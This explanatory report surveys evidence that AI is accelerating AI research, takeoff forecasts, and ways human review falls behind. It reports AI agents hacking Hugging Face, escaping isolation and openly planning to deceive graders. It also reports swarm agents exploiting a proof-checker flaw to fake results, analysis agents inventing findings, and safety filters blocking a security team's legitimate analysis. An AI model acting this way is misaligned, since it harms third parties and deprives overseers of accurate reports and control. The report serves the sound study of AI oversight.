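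Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate in outline, but they cannot check the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI or for expecting the acceleration to continue. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who saw the evidence, were unsure how to combine it because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Another team with the same data might have reached a different figure. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

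Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety commitments, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". The concern about competitors is reasonable, since spreading the methods could make the acceleration worse. But it also gives the company more reason to withhold evidence of rapid acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

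Anthropic had a financial interest in how people saw the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might value a company that can use its products to improve them. The same finding could also bring stricter regulation, so Anthropic's incentives were mixed. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

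Some evidence suggests that METR did not simply repeat Anthropic's message. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was below a factor of 2, and METR judged that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. More troubling, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capability and safety research before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore estimates how fast capability research is moving, but not whether safety research is keeping up.

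### The companies' own measures

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

If that 26 percent of the work once took 26 percent of researchers' time, and AI now did it instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

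In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of growth from almost nothing is weak evidence for this forecast. The first 25 percent of the work to be automated is probably the easiest, and progress could slow when only the difficult parts remain. METR's *Notes* include a simple forecasting model from February 2026 that put 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032. That model predates the recent acceleration, but the gap of about five years shows how much the forecasts depend on the method used.

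OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. By its own measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As with Anthropic's index, outsiders can't independently verify the progress the company has reported so far.

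### Research that is harder to grade

The evidence for acceleration is strongest where success is easy to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied research where success is not easy to check. They took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

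Two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, and Anthropic's newest internal models may do better. But the failures came at the stage that automated tests cover least. An agent can write working code and run every experiment it planned, yet produce a result that experts on the question would not accept.

Test results can also overstate how useful AI agents are for ordinary programming. METR found in March 2026 that when code changes written by recent AI agents passed a standard test, the software projects' maintainers would still reject roughly half of them. If the code needs extensive repair, researchers save less time than they appear to.

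In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubted that the acceleration was visible, because he read performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. He wrote in September, before METR published its estimate with Anthropic's unreleased models. Both could be right, because models may improve quickly on tasks with clear answers while making little progress on the research problems that matter most. METR was unsure how far its estimate applied to less well-defined work. It also listed reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and cases in which the index had understated the effect of new models in practice.

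### Whether the acceleration will compound

The most dramatic forecast comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the discoveries that make better use of it. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, discoveries must come three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
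2. Discoveries need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments follows its old trend, research labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

She compares the result to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. The polls are weak support, for the reasons METR gave. The estimate also depends heavily on the second step. If discoveries come 2.5 times as fast, equal importance (an exponent of 0.5) implies about six times as much labour. That figure drops to under four if labour matters more (0.7) and rises to about 21 if it matters less (0.3).

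If the speed-up compounds through the feedback loop, Cotra writes, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

METR's estimate does not show that this compounding has begun. The factor of 1.9 compares two average rates, so it would be the same for a company that moved once to a higher speed and stayed there as for one whose speed was still rising. Brinsa reports that the newest internal models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but the pace may still be steady after a lasting change. In Cotra's model, the speedup AI gives researchers has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and has to grow faster still to raise it.

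If AI's effect on researchers doubles every four months, about as fast as the polls suggest, it will grow eightfold in a year. As a rough estimate, under the equal-importance assumption, discoveries would then come about 2.8 times as fast as they do now. Starting from twice the original pace, and with training compute on its old trend, overall progress would reach about 4.7 times the original pace by the end of the year. The year would bring about three years of progress at the original pace, or less as new ideas get harder to find. That would severely test oversight, but progress could go much further within the year only if the doublings themselves sped up.

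The tasks that people still do would also have to shrink. If AI makes a researcher ten times as fast overall, the work it cannot speed up must previously have taken at most a tenth of that researcher's time, or at most a fortieth for a fortyfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues' point about processes that AI cannot improve applies here, since AI at Anthropic could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

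METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its final assessment. If AI labour did double the pace without a faster supply of chips for experiments, that would count against Whitfill and Wu's most pessimistic estimate, in which extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

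Later models should help distinguish between these possibilities. If the acceleration is compounding, as Cotra fears, the factor should rise well above 2 within months, even on tests that don't depend on Anthropic's choice of tasks. If AI has mainly reduced the time spent writing code, the factor should stay near its present level, then fall as researchers run out of easy discoveries from the experiments AI has made practical.

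## From automated AI research to broad cognitive ability

A company could automate all of its AI research and still have systems that are poor at everything else. Making a language model train faster doesn't require knowing how to run a hospital or judge a witness. If the new abilities were limited to AI research, an intelligence explosion would produce systems that are very good at building AI models, and controlling them would be a much smaller problem. The case for alarm therefore depends on a further stage, broad cognitive automation, at which AI systems can do most intellectual work.

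The gap between the two stages depends on which abilities AI research requires. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that it requires so many that AI might take over ordinary jobs first. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, agree that the abilities are broad but expect companies to automate research early, because they have strong incentives and good data, and the work requires only cognitive skills. If Erdil and Barnett are right, fully automated research is harder to reach, but the systems that reach it will already be good at much else. It is therefore hard to argue both that research takes too many skills to automate soon and that a system with those skills would be narrow.

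### How research skill could broaden

Automated researchers could build new training environments, which are simulated tasks with a score that a model learns to raise. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest some for research itself, in which a model could try to replicate a paper, predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or guess which breakthroughs came in the six months after its training data ends. Building these environments is largely programming, so automated programmers could produce similar ones for accounting or logistics. Scoring is the hard part, because a program can check whether the books balance but can't easily check whether a reorganisation was wise.

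When work can be scored reliably, models can also learn from synthetic data, such as their own successful attempts. When it can't, progress may depend on better training methods. People learn a new job from a few examples and some criticism, and a method that let AI systems do the same would help in every field. Nobody knows how hard such a method would be to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 30 percent chance that AI systems would have to overcome a scientific obstacle of this kind even to get from excellent coding to excellent research.

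Cheaper copies also help. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in under three years. At such prices, a company could run a specialist system for every profession. But running more copies of a system doesn't by itself add a skill the system lacks, such as judging people accurately.

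These routes work best where feedback is fast and automatic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology will speed up most, and particle physics and drug development much less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. Management and diplomacy are also difficult because the results of a decision may take years to appear, and even then experts may disagree about whether it was a good one.

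Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is already visible inside AI companies. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark, while data from OpenAI and Google show that systems do far worse on messy internal work. The reach of OpenAI's systems, measured by the tasks they complete 80 percent of the time, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. The strongest evidence of acceleration and the strongest evidence of a shortfall therefore come from different companies.

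### The AI 2027 milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the rest of the takeoff would take if training compute stopped growing.

| Milestone | Ability | Research speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
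|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's work in AI research | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human researcher's whole job | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

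At each milestone the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. The speed-up is the pace of software progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. People alone would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. At a constant speed-up of 25 that work would take nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the speed-up rises smoothly from 25 to 250, which gives about three and a half months. Professional forecasters they consulted estimated a year.

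The coder speeds up research only fivefold because coding is a small part of the delay. Even if code is written a hundred times as fast, researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guesses for several indirect gains, such as giving one urgent project all the chips for a while and stopping failed experiments early. They got 5.8 and rounded it down to 5.

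For the superhuman researcher they started from people working 30 times as fast and adjusted step by step:

- With the same chips, each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing per hour of work. From small polls, they estimated that this cuts the pace to 22 percent of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7.
- Thirty times as many researchers multiply that by 3.
- Making every researcher as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5.
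- Copies of one system share blind spots, which roughly halves the total.

The result is 26. An estimate based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies was 24. The method that had produced 5.8 for the coder gave 417, but that answer was set aside because it felt too high.

The evidence for the later figures is even weaker. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The typical answer was about 6 times, with a factor of about 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. The superintelligent researcher is by definition two such jumps above the best person, so they squared 3.25 to get about 10, then multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. A further factor of 8, also a guess, gives the 2,000 for superintelligence.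 Both figures extrapolate from the gap between good and excellent human researchers to a level of skill nobody has observed.

Large speed-ups are conceivable. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if AI picks experiments that are twice as valuable, progress doubles even though each experiment takes as long as before. This is their answer to the objection that a task taking a tenth of researchers' time limits the gain to tenfold if AI can't speed it up. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how a 2,500-fold speed-up might come about, with tenfold better choices of experiment and five times as much learned from each. Together those two gains give a factor of 50, so the other savings, such as avoiding bugs, would have to supply another factor of 50.

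Only the last step in the table covers the move from AI research to everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that skill at AI research transfers well, so breadth accounts for about 40 percent of the step. The step takes about two months in their simulation. (The median dates in the table are further apart because medians of such lopsided estimates can't simply be added.) If breadth were four times as large a jump as they assume, people alone would need roughly 450 years for the step by their formula, instead of 95. With AI, the step would lengthen only from two months to about nine, because research would already be going hundreds of times as fast.

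The forecast therefore depends less on the size of the gap than on whether faster AI research can close it. If a system can learn some part of medicine only by watching patients recover, making software research 250 times faster does little to speed up that learning. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for superintelligence, which runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, allows for some such obstacle.

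### The revision of November 2026

The forecasters first moved their dates later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that the forecast for superintelligence moved to 2034. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group judged progress to be at about two thirds of the scenario's pace. By April, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved back towards earlier dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly in August.

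Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), their chart places AI that beats top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

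Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and even their most aggressive forecast from August had given it a chance of less than 4 percent. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
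| Straight-line growth in skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research that Anthropic's AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The model's date moves later if its runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks, and an error in either would shift several dates together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible mistakes and reached no firm conclusion about why their August model had failed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi welcomes the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance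 of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as the default. The forecast dates have shifted by years within twelve months, which makes them a poor basis for any plan that depends on one of them being right.

### Forethought's smaller explosion

Davidson and Houlden's estimates for Forethought describe a milder event, which would probably fit more than three but fewer than ten years of progress into one. The central path in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* fits 118 years of human work into 13 months, but the two forecasts define a year differently. Forethought counts years of ordinary AI progress, during which the supply of chips also grows. *Takeoff Forecast* counts the years people would need with a fixed staff and fixed hardware while ideas got harder to find. A year under those conditions brings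 much less progress.

Some of the gap reflects real disagreement about r, the returns to research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4, while Davidson's best guess fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing a new method needs to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities the old method could never have reached. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who would not match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but they think this is too little.

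The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the right figure is 4, because researchers have no good way to measure gains of this kind. The answer matters a great deal for how broad AI's abilities would become. If better software mostly reduces the computing power that existing abilities require, an explosion could end with vast numbers of systems much like today's. If it mostly creates new abilities, the same effort could produce systems that surpass people in fields where AI is now weak.

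### Which abilities come first

The order in which AI gains abilities can matter as much for oversight as when it gains the last of them. Suppose AI became superhuman at mathematics and finding software flaws while it was still poor at long-term planning and reading people. Engineers could use it to repair the systems that confine other AI. Governments would also have clear proof that machines can surpass human ability, while people could still outmanoeuvre them. If AI became good at planning and persuasion first, it might talk its supervisors out of a restriction before they had any tool for checking its reasons.

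AI may become skilled enough to escape containment before it is broadly superhuman. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicts that AI will frighten people with hacking before it does so with bioterrorism, partly because it is improving so quickly at coding. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from broadly superhuman, but they hacked well enough to escape their isolation.

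AI may also develop strong social skills before it reaches broad superintelligence. Way Into AI reports that the top five models now outscore the best people at a bluffing game modelled on Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. The game's makers published the result themselves, without peer review, and winning a game falls far short of manipulating a safety team that knows the stakes. Still, the result counts against assuming that social skills will be the last abilities AI acquires.

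Defences also develop at different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence, since both are largely digital. In biology, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people one by one. An AI system skilled in biology could therefore do the most harm if it arrived before safeguards against misuse.

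### Reasons to expect more time

How much AI's uneven abilities would delay a fast transition depends on which skills lag. Many people see the unevenness as a reason for calm. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with many more practical skills for a complex world, according to Antena 3. Naam's evidence from inside companies supports him. If weak judgement about people or priorities also holds back AI research, unevenness delays the whole process. But if AI is strong at research, weaknesses elsewhere don't stop the feedback loop, and automated researchers can work on removing them.

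Murray also argues that the real world changes slowly, and the evidence for this is better. Observer argues that institutions and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb the AI already in use, even if all progress stopped. Chan and colleagues add that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back new technology even after AI surpasses people generally. These limits make sudden change across the economy less likely, but they give less protection against a loss of control that begins inside one company's data centre, where the systems need only computers.

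The institutions that oversee AI are slow too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Regulators and company boards would have just as little time, so the inertia that delays the effects of AI would also delay the response to it.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in 2026 that intelligence will grow through many interacting agents. This fits today's practice better than the idea of one machine redesigning itself, and it gives people more places to intervene, such as the rules by which agents exchange work. The *AI 2027* forecast also involves many agents, since its superhuman researcher is a workforce of about 200,000 running copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower their estimate of that workforce's speed-up because the copies think alike. A more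 varied population might avoid that loss and progress faster.

With many agents, overseers would also have to watch what the agents can do as a group. Each agent might have modest ability and pass its own tests, while a dangerous skill appeared only when they worked together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already begun to cooperate without anyone planning it.

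## How human review falls behind

The fourth premise in the case for alarm is that people's capacity to check and correct AI systems does not speed up as much as AI research does. This could happen in four ways. AI systems may produce more than people can read. A review may finish after newer systems have replaced the one it examined. Reviewers may stop looking closely because the work is nearly always fine. People who no longer do the research may lose the skill to judge it. A company that solves one of these problems can still have the others. For example, hiring more reviewers lets a company read more of the output, but it doesn't help reviewers who can't understand what they read.

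### Too much to read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares how much automated researchers would write with how much people could read. In its example, 10,000 AI agents each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, which adds up to 10 million tokens a second, or about 10^12 a day. 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, get through 600 million words a week, or about 10^8 a day. The agents' output is about ten thousand times larger, so it hardly matters that a token is usually a little shorter than a word.

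Lermen expects the gap to widen. The world's computing capacity for AI has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grows with it, within four years the agents will write about a million times as much as the same 1,000 people can read.

The number of agents is realistic. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time on one internal platform in August 2026, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). The speed is more doubtful because agents spend time waiting for experiments, though Lermen argues that a company would give the idle computing power to other agents. Even at a tenth of the speed, the gap would be a thousandfold. The total is also plausible, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could generate about ten times as much.

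The gap between how much AI systems write and how much people can read exaggerates the problem, because nobody reads everything that human researchers write either. A research manager reads reports and looks at the details when something seems wrong. It is more useful to compare how much people can read with how much they need to read.

Chan and colleagues use a figure of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day. At that rate, the agents would do about 1.7 million days of research every day. The 1,000 readers could read about 50 words on each day of research, which is enough for a short summary but leaves no time to check whether the summary is true.

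Most of the work may not need even that. Suppose an average project takes 20 researcher-days and ends in a 2,000-word report. The agents would finish about 86,000 projects a day, and the reports alone would contain twice as many words as the readers could read. But if only one project in a hundred changes what the company builds, fewer than 900 reports a day matter. A reader could spend most of a working day on each of those.

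So 1,000 people could keep up if they knew which reports to read. If AI systems choose the reports, people depend on them to choose honestly and competently. Some harm would never appear in a report. An agent might copy private data during an experiment that fails, and the only trace would be in a log that nobody planned to open.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left a record of this kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each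 were only one million tokens long, one person reading at Lermen's pace would need about 30 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. METR says the work would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time available. But the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which could make deceptive acts look more innocent. METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people could investigate by hand.

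Hugging Face had a smaller version of the same problem. Its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reports.

### Reviews that finish too late

A review can cover everything that matters and still come too late. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, where progress accelerates, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. A three-month review that starts at the beginning of that period spans about 0.7 doublings, so by its end the newest software is about 1.6 times as good as the version under review.

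After nine doublings, the next one takes about 0.38 months, or less than twelve days. At that pace, a three-month review spans about eight doublings, and by its end the newest software is roughly 250 times as good as the version under review. Reviewers would have to finish in about eight days to keep the gap as small as it was at the start.

This calculation holds the pace fixed after the ninth doubling, because the equation breaks down soon afterwards. But human review can fall behind even without continued acceleration. In the fading case, where r is 0.8, a three-month review that began just after a tenfold jump in pace would span about five doublings.

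Software that is 250 times as good by this measure is not necessarily 250 times as dangerous. If the newer systems mostly do the same things more efficiently, much of an old review still applies. The review is least useful when the newer systems have abilities that the reviewed system lacked. A company could also wait for each review before building on the system, in which case a slow review would delay its work rather than reduce its control.

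The dates of the Hugging Face incident show how slow detection can be at an ordinary pace of progress.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's models are already using improvised message boards |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests and resets the affected system |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
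| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert draws OpenAI's attention to other activity by its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

The earlier dates come from METR and the later ones from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also traces the activity that led up to the attack back to May. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, which had needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several of them.

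Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The attack was already over when the subsequent pauses in training began.

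OpenAI failed first at the observing step of the oversight loop. It reports that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, so a person who opened the right transcript at the right time could have understood what was going on.

Better monitoring might have shortened the delay considerably. The tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that one of these safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The incident is therefore strong evidence of what can happen without monitoring, but weaker evidence that monitoring was impossible.

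Misconduct spread much faster in an experiment at Google DeepMind. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, posted by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues on 3 September 2026, describes the experiment. As tbreak reports, the team ran 100 agents on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them they were peers at a scientific conference. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, written in a formal language so that a program could check the proofs. They shared a library of results and could message one another or post on a public board.

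The researchers had told the agents not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Cheating began when the agents reached the harder open conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, the method spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes agents had used fake solutions on all the remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents resisted by auditing the fakes, boycotting the task or filing complaints. One sent the organisers a technical report with a fix, Frontier reports, but people read the complaints only after it was over.

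Nobody was watching the complaint box, as skybrian points out in a forum post that quotes the paper. Volume was not the obstacle, because a complaint takes a minute or two to read. The system was isolated, so the researchers could let events run without stepping in. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a company's staff would ignore such warnings, but it does show how quickly they might have to respond. Staff who checked the box once an hour would more likely than not have missed the whole 27 minutes.

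### Reviewers who stop looking

Lermen argues that even if the volume were manageable, people would disengage, checking a system's work less after it had been right a few times. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described this pattern, known as complacency, in 2010, drawing on research into earlier automation. Lermen expects it to be worse in AI research, where even a careful spot check is difficult.

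Reviewers can become complacent as a system improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 changes to a program each day and one in 500 has a serious fault. The reviewer sees a serious fault every two weeks. If the system gets ten times better, faults appear every 20 weeks instead, and it is natural to skim after months of finding nothing. If the company also makes ten times as many changes, its reviewers receive as many serious faults as before but are less prepared to catch them.

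Programmers are the first large group to work under these conditions. Most teams change shared code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before the team accepts, or "merges", them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of how AI affects that process, covering 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

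The company reached that point in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept growing with experience. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and a larger share of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

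The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. If the 68 percent share applies to the doubled number of pull requests, about 64 now go in without human review for every 11 that did before.

Yet the company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and it didn't have to undo or repair merged changes more often. This is evidence against the idea that quality collapses as soon as people review less. If human reviewers had been catching many obvious faults, the company should have had to undo more changes once they reviewed less. Perhaps the AI-written code was good, or the AI reviewers caught what people missed.

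But neither rate measures how good the reviews were. The merge rate could hold steady because the code is as good as ever or because tired reviewers are approving whatever arrives. A team undoes a change only when someone notices that it causes trouble, so the rate of undone changes leaves out weaknesses nobody has found yet. That rate is also per change, so if it holds steady while the number of changes doubles, the number of faulty changes doubles too. Nobody at this company was trying to get bad code past the reviewers, as a misaligned system might.

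He and colleagues warn that the company was unusually well suited to AI tools, and that developers chose when to start using them. The doubling may therefore overstate what other companies could expect. Reviewers would face similar pressure wherever output grew as much.

Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat the code. Among contributors who operate fleets of agents, the human review rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use. It later fell below 30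 percent, or to about 40 percent in projects that stayed active throughout. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests they were paying less attention.

Other findings point the opposite way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people, even though projects merged them faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that newcomers' AI-assisted changes got less scrutiny than core members' did. In the sample for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, the typical project merged almost nothing without review. The studies cover different projects and count reviews differently, but together they suggest that some teams have let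 AI-written work through with little scrutiny while others have kept up, and that complacency therefore depends partly on how a team organises its work.

### Losing the skill to judge

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what a mistake looks like, and people mostly learn that by doing research. Someone who has lost weeks to a hidden bug becomes suspicious of results that look too clean. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the people who rejected the AI agents' papers had worked on the same questions themselves. If AI systems do all such work, fewer people will have that background each year. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems.

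Experienced researchers would get out of practice, and newcomers might never learn the skill, because the simple tasks people learn on are among the first that AI takes over. The faster the field moved, the sooner the knowledge of anyone who had stopped doing hands-on work would be out of date.

Of the four failures, this one has the least direct evidence, and what there is so far comes from programming. He and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the ability to check and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that sustained reliance on AI can erode it. They also cite a study in which the extra output left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. But they mention a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble than usual taking over code that others had written with AI. None of this work measures how fast a researcher's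 judgement would fade, and AI might slow the loss by explaining new methods to people.

Reviewers' loss of understanding would be the hardest failure to notice, because a reviewer who no longer understands the work can still approve it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing how well people understand the research. One simple test would be to plant known errors in a few pieces of research and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure attention as well as skill, and it would give reviewers a reason to keep looking for errors.

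### Reviewing samples, decisions and results

The heads of any large organisation read very little of what it produces. They look at samples, make the important decisions and judge the rest by its results. People could oversee AI research the same way, and under some conditions this works well.

Reviewing a random sample of work can reveal common faults, such as sloppiness or widespread cheating, but is likely to miss a single act of sabotage among many pieces. If one piece in a hundred has a certain fault, a sample of 300 will contain at least one example about 95 percent of the time, however large the total is. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 pieces, the same sample has about a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

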